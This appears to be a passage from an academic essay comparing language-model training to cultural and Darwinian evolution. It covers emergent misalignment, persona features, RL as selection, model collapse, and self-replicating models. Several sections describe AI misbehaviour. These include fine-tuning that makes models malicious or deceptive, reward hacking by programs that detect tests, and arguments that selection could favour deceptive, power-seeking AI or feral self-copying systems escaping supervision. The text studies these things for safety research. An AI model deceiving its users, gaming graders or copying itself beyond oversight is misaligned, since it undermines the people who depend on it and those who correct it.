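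They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, who never claimed that the Assistant is one consistent character. Some of the triggers for these personas fit that account less well. If the training instructions had told the model to misbehave, a similar-looking instruction could trigger the misconduct even when it meant the opposite. A person looking for evidence of character probably wouldn't take an instruction to be honest as a sign of malice, so part of the effect seems to come from how the instructions look.

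Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a character. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction made the Spanish predictable, so producing it required little change to the model's general behaviour.

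The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misconduct once the instruction was removed. An instruction worded like an effective one, but with no mention of flaws in the code, had no such effect. Since the method works for Spanish as well as for malice, its success is weaker evidence for the character account than it first appears. A learner that changes only to the extent that its instructions don't already explain the training examples would behave the same way for any trait.

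Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment when the training data showed no wrongdoing. They trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models began to give some misaligned answers on other subjects. Popular tastes didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues propose that the model detects malign intent even here. People who announce such tastes online may often be trying to provoke, but that explanation came after the result, and it is easy to find a character that fits almost any outcome.

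### Evidence about the mechanism

Nadaf's experiment compares two explanations. In the first, training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, which affects every topic because the model uses that estimate everywhere. In the second, training changes the parameters in whatever way helps with the narrow task, and some of those parameters happen to affect other behaviour, so the misconduct would be a side effect that occurs without the model adopting a character.

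To find a representation of the speaker, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in internal activity had to come from the description. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misconduct than concentrating it in one. One would expect this if the data were evidence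 about a speaker, since someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be bad in general.

The experiment has weaknesses, most of which Nadaf states. It used a single model, and removing the reckless direction also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have blocked more than a character. The direction came from a model that had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether pretraining created it. When Nadaf repeated Betley and colleagues' central comparison, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

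In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a pretrained model's internal activity on particular questions, and from it could predict how misaligned the model's answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. Misalignment spread unevenly across the questions, and this partly reflects something the model had before it was trained to misbehave. The model might simply represent the training examples and some of the test questions in similar ways, in which case the pattern needn't come from a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explores this simpler explanation by measuring similarity between representations, and criticises the persona explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity.

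The result that bears most directly on the difference between modelling a trait and adopting it comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied four openly available models and found that fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written documents alone didn't reliably cause the change, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses made from the same content did.

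Only the form of the content differed. Plausibly, a document about a manipulator teaches the model about manipulators, whereas an exchange in which the assistant manipulates someone teaches it that the assistant is a manipulator. If so, the corpus supplies the characters but usually doesn't determine which one the assistant adopts. That would also help explain why OpenAI's stories about badly behaved AI systems had so little effect on what its models did.

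### Telling a character from an actress

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character is important to how current systems behave, but not that it fully explains their behaviour. Post-training might also give the network goals of its own. A popular drawing in the field depicts such a network as an alien monster, the shoggoth, holding up a smiling mask. At the other extreme, the network might be like an operating system, running the Assistant without having any goals itself. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches characters whenever the user seems to be getting bored. Such a system would act to keep the user's attention even if none of its characters cared about it.

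Marks and colleagues also don't know whether their account will remain accurate. Programs have learned to play chess and Go extremely well from rewards alone, without any human games, so they pursue winning without borrowing anyone's character. As developers increase the share of training that rewards successful results, language models could acquire goals in a similar way. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account still worked as well as before, but they offer no measurement of this. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select a model for human concepts such as "helpful" without much difficulty, but it calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior and considers it risky to rely on the theory for the safety of superintelligence.

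Strange behaviour doesn't easily refute the character account. Language models have made mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limited abilities of the network that simulates the Assistant, much as a novelist who is bad at physics will write a physicist badly. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if it were applied too freely, any behaviour that didn't suit the character could be attributed to poor simulation.

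A better test is to look at what a model does when the Assistant isn't speaking. In one experiment, a user wrote that they would toss a coin and set a harmless probability problem if it came up heads, or ask for a way to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The user's message broke off at "it came up", and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pretrained model it came from typically gave each side about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin. The difference between the models persisted across 50 versions of the test.

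This result is some evidence against the view that a post-trained model only predicts text and plays the Assistant on request, because the Assistant's preferences affected somebody else's words. It doesn't support the idea of the actress much either, since the preference it revealed was one the Assistant already expressed. Training may have made that preference part of how the network works in general, which would be a thorough kind of adoption. Or the network may have learned to predict conversations in which events tend to match the Assistant's preferences.

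A preference would be evidence of an actress behind the characters if it appeared whichever character the model played, was unlikely to be held by any character the model had learned, and persisted even when it made the portrayal worse. Researchers could look for such a preference by having a model play many characters with conflicting aims and checking whether the outcomes still lean in one direction.

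Researchers could also examine how a model deceives. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers sincerely. A detector developed on stories about liars might catch the lying character but would probably miss the switch to the sincere one. If such detectors increasingly missed deception by heavily post-trained models, that would be a reason to think the models' behaviour no longer comes mainly from characters they learned from people.

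## Selection, of a model's outputs and of whole models

During pretraining, the corpus contains the correct next token for every prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a reward determines which kinds become more common. This part of post-training therefore looks much more like variation and selection.

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse a common version of the procedure. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, picking words at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose it writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The procedure subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. A gradient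 step then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training a model by rewarding some of its answers loosely fits Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The answers differ, some kinds become more common than others, and later answers resemble the rewarded ones. But answers don't have offspring. The model writes each new one from scratch, after gradient descent has moved its parameters in a calculated direction.

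The answers also aren't random in the way mutations are. A model asked for the area of a triangle will mostly write geometry, using methods it learned from people who wrote about triangles. Most of its attempts are relevant before any are rewarded, so selection explains less of the result than it would if the attempts were random like mutations.

### The reweighting formula

Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that the model doesn't lose its fluency while it pursues the reward. Training then tries to maximise

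average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

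The old probability is the starting model's chance of giving a particular answer to a question. The term exp(reward/β) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the reward divided by β. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each answer's new probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all possible answers. The table shows the calculation for a question with three possible answers and β = 0.5.

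| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.259 |

Answer C has the highest reward and is now 26 times as likely as before, but the unrewarded answer A is still the most likely because its initial probability was so much higher. A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence. C's probability would be 0.94 with β = 0.2 and only 0.025 with β = 2.

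Evolutionary theory has an equation of the same form, the replicator equation. For separate generations it is

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

In the example, exp(reward/β) takes the place of fitness, and the average fitness is the sum of the products, 2.11. Answer A has a fitness of 1, which is below average, so its share falls by about half although nothing penalised it directly. Rad and colleagues use the continuous version of the equation, in which each type grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on how far its fitness is above or below the average.

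The likeness is real, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is a kind of evolution, because the same formula also describes how to revise beliefs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it this way, with the starting model as the initial belief and the reward as evidence. The earlier calculation about conscientious and malicious programmers had this form too.

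With β = 0.5, a reward of 10 multiplies an answer's old probability by about 485 million, but an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) attributes this to the penalty, which would become infinite if the new model gave any probability to something the starting model ruled out. The replicator equation has the same limitation, so biologists need mutation as well as selection to explain new types.

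*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token some probability, though the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a 1% chance, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. In practice, the model will never write that answer during training, so the answer can't be rewarded.

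Real training also only approximates the formula, since nobody can list every possible answer, and some developers leave out the penalty. Rad and colleagues find that without it, whichever of several equally good answers was most common at the start eventually takes over. The ordinary replicator equation would instead leave equally fit types in their original proportions. The result is closer to conformist learning, in which people copy the majority and so make a common practice more common. If most people solve a problem by algebra and a few draw a diagram, training without the penalty could eliminate the diagram even though both methods score equally well.

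### When the grader makes mistakes

Selection favours whatever the grader accepts. Rad and colleagues measure a grader's quality as the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Software tests that pass 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones have a quality of 0.7. In their theory, a grader with any quality above zero leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, only more slowly. At zero the model makes no steady progress, and below zero it gets worse. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling when the quality dropped below about zero.

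Their theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass the grader. This is generous, because if one kind of wrong answer always passes, such as a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results, selection will favour it however good the grader is on average. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) applies the replicator equation to training with human judges. It concludes, less reassuringly, that training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misaligned behaviour if the judges' choices are biased.

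### Whether selection adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model could already give, the abilities of the finished model come from pretraining, and so mostly from people. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has a chance of

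1 − 0.98¹²⁸ = 0.92

of solving the problem within 128 attempts, so a high k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and visual problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

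Both can happen at once. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, so that 256 attempts at each will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its chance to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but it can now solve only one of the problems, because training has eliminated a rare but useful method.

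Lucky guesses could inflate a starting model's score when it has hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The starting model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did expand the range of problems it could solve. So in these experiments new methods came from a teacher rather than from trial and error. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts, but that the questions models could no longer solve outnumbered those they could newly solve.

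Later studies found exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Their most common result agreed with that of Yue and colleagues. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the starting model seldom solved, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code had opposite effects on the model's coverage.

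Cheng and colleagues also classified the methods the larger model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming question, the starting model always compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

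This doesn't establish that the methods were new to the model. If the starting model uses a method 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of not including it. Cheng and colleagues themselves explain the gains on BoxNet without new methods. If training raises a method's frequency from once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100, the chance of seeing it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. Selection in a population can likewise make a rare variant common when the variant already exists there.

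Selection may also build new abilities out of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve lets it construct long solutions that were absent before. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. If practice on the separate steps raises each success rate to 95%, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. The steps came from pretraining, but the starting model would almost never have produced all of them correctly in one attempt. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but describes the evidence for completely new skills as unclear.

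Part of the dispute is about the word "new". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding a model's abilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. When the task is to write a single answer, almost nothing could meet this standard, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues note that a program picking words at random would too. The useful comparison is therefore over a realistic number of attempts, and by that measure a combination that the starting model produces once in ten million attempts is new for practical purposes.

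How training treats failures may also matter. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), rewarding correct answers made the model repeat wording from earlier successes, while penalising wrong answers led to more wording that hadn't appeared before. New wording is only a rough sign of a new method, but the result makes sense, since a penalty makes one answer less likely without specifying which others should become more likely. Other evidence suggests that training leaves much of the model's inner workings unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that this kind of training improved arithmetic by changing the final choice of output, not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

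*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a conditional consensus that training sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That is a fair reading of these results, but most of them come from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so the results are poor evidence about what much longer training could do to larger models.

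### What more reinforcement learning would change

As developers devote more of training to reinforcement learning, the corpus still supplies the model's first attempts, but it has less influence on which ones training reinforces. This alone doesn't make the process less cultural, since people also choose among the practices they inherit.

Where the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, the corpus still strongly influences which ones the model gives. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that, in the penalised version, answers with the same reward keep their old proportions relative to each other. If people comment their code politely three times as often as rudely, and the tests ignore comments, the model should keep roughly that ratio among its correct programs. Without the penalty, the share of polite comments would probably grow.

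This applies to competing answers to the same question, but training can also change behaviour on other tasks that nobody rewarded, because all the model's answers depend on the same parameters. Cheng and colleagues gave their two models the same mathematics problems, and one model improved on many tasks outside mathematics while the other got worse on them.

Where the reward does distinguish between answers, repeated training can move a model far from human writing. The penalty only measures distance from the current starting point, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* describes training in rounds, each starting from the result of the last. If β = 0.5 and an answer earns one more unit of reward than its rivals, each round multiplies its odds against them by 7.4. After seven rounds, an answer that began with a probability of one in a million would be more likely than not. This assumes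 that the model writes the answer often enough for the reward to affect it, which is doubtful at first.

The cultural reading gradually becomes less accurate as a model undergoes more reinforcement learning. After a little, it explains both where the model's methods came from and how common they are. After a lot, it may still explain where the parts of those methods came from, but how they are combined depends more on what earned rewards. Game-playing programs that learn from rewards alone are the extreme case.

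### Model lineages as a Darwinian population

Selection also acts on finished models, since developers keep and build on some and abandon others. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) argues that this is the level at which Darwinian theory applies. He treats gradient descent as development, like the growth of an organism, and whole models and their lineages as the population.

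He lists the conditions under which this works. New models must inherit a good deal from their parents, such as weights, training data or methods. They must differ from one another in heritable ways. Developers must be more likely to copy or build on models that perform better in use, and they must judge each model as a whole. These are Lewontin's conditions applied to products, and the families of published models that Laufer and colleagues traced seem to meet at least the inheritance condition.

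Engineers see what went wrong and design a remedy, so the variation isn't blind. Laboratories also adopt each other's methods, so innovations don't stay within one lineage. Dalla Riva thinks both features only speed up progress towards the same result. More serious problems arise if a model's success depends heavily on which rivals exist, if users' demands change quickly, or if engineers change their goals. He doesn't claim that the commercial market meets his assumptions, which he considers more plausible for small laboratory populations.

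One of his experiments combines selection with learning from text. He trained very small models to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. He removed the brackets from part of each model's training code, and the fraction of code that kept them was a heritable trait. He then selected models for how well they could tell valid code from code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Each model learned about brackets from code that people had written, but selection among models determined how much of the code kept its brackets in later generations. Large developers do something similar, less systematically, when they reuse a successful model's data recipe.

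### Domesticated and feral systems

In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that natural selection will act on AI systems, because they vary, some are more successful than others, and developers retain and copy the features of the successful ones. Selection could work quickly because digital generations are short. He expects competing companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to whichever systems are most effective, and he expects these systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where favours are returned, and he doubts that either condition would hold between people and much more capable machines.

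In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Selfishness is common in wild species because blind selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are closer to domesticated animals, since people control which ones get copied and released.

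They don't equate domesticated with safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select for lethal machines. They claim that the outcome depends on what the selectors want. Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers and regulators punish crashes, so flying has become safer.

This is a good reply to the argument that machines meeting Lewontin's conditions will become selfish. It is less convincing as an account of what developers will get, because breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A passenger will notice a plane crash, but a user may not notice that a model has flattered or misled her, and may even prefer the model that does. The selection is still domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense,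 since people control it, but it spreads a trait that nobody would knowingly choose.

Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that an intelligent system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to increase over many generations without developers responding, and Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect that. They are right that selection between models wouldn't explain where the first selfish motive came from, but that motive could come from the corpus or from reinforcement learning within one training run, and selection could then fail to remove it. They recognise that deception could cause a catastrophe in other ways and leave those outside their argument. They also set aside the argument that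 self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, an argument that doesn't depend on natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would have gone feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Selection would then favour the systems best at surviving and spreading, whatever people wanted. But they doubt that such selection would last, since highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection.

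### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models can evolve in this way. A model that copies its own file makes an exact duplicate, so nothing new appears for selection to act on. Hintze therefore had models reproduce through text. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", each model writes a short program. A separate computer environment runs the program, which trains a new model to write that same program. Because the model picks each character at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, it sometimes makes a mistake, which its offspring inherits.

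These errors are random variation in the biologist's sense, and most of them do harm. The first model had 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of each model's 20 offspring were exact copies, and every altered one failed to reproduce. One error saved the new model under a name that the environment didn't recognise. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, an error in a comment passed harmlessly to all 20 offspring in the next generation.

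He then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, only 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies. He gave every model the same amount of computation, so models that copied accurately and used little of it left more working descendants. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, almost entirely because of two mutations that spread through the population. In an earlier attempt, he had selected only for speed of replication. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took over, the offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

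Parts of the program that did not affect selection decayed. Hintze gave one lineage a short story, and within 300 steps the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another lineage carried 100 facts, of which 26 changed over the same period. A third carried instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Hintze selected for how well these instructions worked, and the lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

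Copying the weights directly, with random changes, worked much worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. On average, their surviving members improved at the block game from 50% to no more than 60%, and at the highest rate most of the populations died out. Twelve other populations stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the instruction that altered the weights. Their copies were then exact, so natural selection had no new variation to act on.

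Hintze also tried reproduction by teaching, in which a real language model of 0.6 billion parameters wrote text and a new model trained on it. After about 2 billion tokens, the new model could copy the reproductive program well, but it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. This took two days on a rented high-end processor. He estimates that making a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

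Most of the experiments used models with little knowledge beyond their own program, and the teaching experiment covered one generation. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original programs, so the replicators didn't arise by themselves. In a separate test, five leading commercial models and two large open ones wrote working programs. Hintze concludes that tiny models can already evolve into narrow specialists, but that large, capable models aren't evolving this way today. He thinks the specialists could be dangerous if someone selected them to exploit a security weakness.

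Hintze's results make Darwinian evolution after an escape look less likely than Boudry and Friederich's comparison with feral animals might suggest, since escaped cats keep producing varied kittens. But the results don't rule out selection among escaped models. If several different models copied themselves exactly, those that spread best would still become more common, even though no new kinds appeared. A model could also pass on what it had learned, as people do, by copying its weights and then training the copy on a collection of text that it had inherited and altered. Hintze discusses this possibility but didn't test it.

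## Repeated transmission, when models learn from text that models wrote

Training a single model shows what it inherits from a corpus, but evolution takes many generations. A preference too weak to notice in one learner can transform a tradition if every later learner shares it. Losses also accumulate, because later learners can't learn a form that has disappeared from the record. Both effects can occur in language models now that developers train them partly on text that earlier models wrote.

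### What a chain of learners converges to

Linguists study repeated transmission through iterated learning, in which each learner works out a language from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of Bayesian learners, who start with beliefs about which languages are likely (the prior) and revise them based on what they hear. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Griffiths and Kalish showed that whatever language the first teacher spoke, the chain eventually produces each possible language in proportion to its probability under the learners' prior.

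Suppose a language can form its past tenses regularly or irregularly, and every learner starts out 80% confident that it is regular. She hears one verb, which matches her teacher's language nine times out of ten. If the verb is irregular, the probability that the language is irregular rises from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

She then picks one of the two languages at random, weighted by her revised probabilities, and teaches it to the next learner. The table shows how many chains would still be irregular if all of them began irregular.

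| Generation | Verb matches the teacher's language 90% of the time | Verb matches 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 43% | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 79% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% |

Both columns approach 20% in the long run, which is what the learners believed before they heard anything. Clearer evidence only delays this. In such a chain, the learners' expectations gradually outweigh the founders' language.

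A language model's inductive bias corresponds to the prior only loosely, since neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research in which other kinds of learner produced similar patterns. It also cites an experiment in which people learned how one quantity depends on another and passed on what they had learned. The chains of learners settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they began with.

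### Losing rare forms by chance

Chains can also change when the learners have no preference. In 2009 Florencia Reali and Griffiths linked Bayesian iterated learning to neutral evolution. *Neutral evolution* (2011) calls this connection important. In neutral evolution, no variant has an advantage, but frequencies still drift because each generation is a finite sample of the one before.

Imagine a collection of 1,000 phrases in which one phrase occurs once. A learner memorises the frequencies and writes 1,000 new phrases at random according to them. The chance that the rare phrase is missing from the new collection is

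(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

A phrase that occurred ten times would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of vanishing. The rare phrase still appears once on average, because some collections contain it two or three times. But if each learner sees only the latest collection, a lost phrase can't return. After ten generations the phrase has disappeared from about 84% of chains, and in the others it is about six times as common as at the start.

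Repeating a chain from the same starting point helps distinguish drift from inductive bias. Drift removes different rare phrases in each chain, while a bias pushes most chains the same way. According to *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015), a bias can favour or oppose settling on a single variant, depending on the learners' prior and how much they hear.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied drift using the works of three authors. A simple program learned which words follow each pair of words, wrote new text, and learned again from the updated corpus. In each generation, the new text replaced a quarter of the corpus in one version and all of it in another. The table shows how much of the original remained after 12 generations.

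| | Words, a quarter replaced | Three-word sequences, a quarter replaced | Words, all replaced | Three-word sequences, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 86% | 72% | 47% | 21% |
| Jane Austen | 85% | 66% | 45% | 17% |
| Charles Darwin | 83% | 66% | 41% | 17% |

Three-word sequences disappeared faster than single words because all three words have to recur in the right order. When Riis put rare misspellings into Austen's novels, the same process of drift removed many of them, along with rare words that Austen did use, because drift doesn't depend on whether a word is an error.

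Riis's program could never write a word that had vanished from its corpus. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so it could still write such a word.

### Model collapse

In an influential 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about improbable events and produce less varied writing, which researchers call model collapse. Later research, which Riis cites, found that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the real data and adding the generated text to it. Collapse is therefore much less of a risk when developers supplement human writing than when they replace it.

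Guo and colleagues wanted to explain which parts of language disappear, and in what order. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so only text passed from one generation to the next. They ran each condition five times.

From theories of cultural evolution they derived five predictions, all of which they report confirming in both models. The results below are for LLaMA-2.

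| Prediction | Result after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity, the most common quarter 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | The regular share rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, 0.48 to 0.70 in German and 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, go before basic grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
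| The match between sentence structure and meaning improves, then worsens | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| The range of word frequencies narrows | A measure of how steeply frequency falls from common to rare words went from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Only the prediction about word forms was tested in all three languages. In English, "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the very common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Word forms became more regular in every language, so drift alone is a poor explanation for the change.

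Guo and colleagues consider the fourth prediction the critical one. It concerns whether sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. The prediction comes from work by the linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues, who found that learning a language makes it simpler, while the need to communicate stops it from becoming too simple to be useful. If learners only have to learn the language, not communicate with it, it should first become more systematic and then degenerate, whereas ordinary model collapse would produce only a decline.

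The early improvement might simply have come from cleaning up messy human text. To check this, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence that the improvement had another cause.

The effect of filtering is clearer. In one condition, a larger model scored each passage on tests such as whether it contained the answers to questions, and the researchers kept the best 70%. The match between structure and meaning was still 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% left it at 0.33, about the same as keeping everything. The difference therefore came from which passages were kept rather than from the smaller amount of text. But the filter is only a substitute for communication, since none of the models had to make itself understood.

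The way the models generated text complicates the comparison with human culture. The researchers used a common setting that favours likely words, and also excluded the least likely ones at each step, so the models didn't write words in proportion to their probabilities. Under the first rule alone, a word with a 10% chance against a single alternative would appear 6% of the time. If the next model learned that frequency exactly and wrote by the same rule, the word would fall to 3%. Some of the loss of rare forms therefore came from how the models wrote, not from any bias in how they learned.

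The other complication is that each generation began with a model already trained on a large human corpus, so the model's biases came partly from its design and partly from human writing. A chain that converges on those biases may be returning to common patterns in human writing. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the biases neural networks would have without that training.

### Whether a trait grows along the chain

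In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mild tendency in the first model grows with each generation. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, then trained each new generation from a fresh copy of the original model on the previous generation's writing. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Stronger traits usually came with less coherent writing, and one superstitious lineage eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

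The result was different when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, starting from the predecessor's weights. Traits then reliably grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When the researchers started every round from the original weights instead, this growth mostly stopped. In these experiments, imitation alone seldom exaggerated a trait, but training on a consistent preference did when its effects could accumulate in the weights.

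### The corpus as a product of selection

Selection that happens before training can still affect a model. Writers abandon drafts, editors reject manuscripts, and readers copy some books and let others disappear. Developers then filter what is left. Riis has a theorem about what a later learner takes from text that people or programs have selected.

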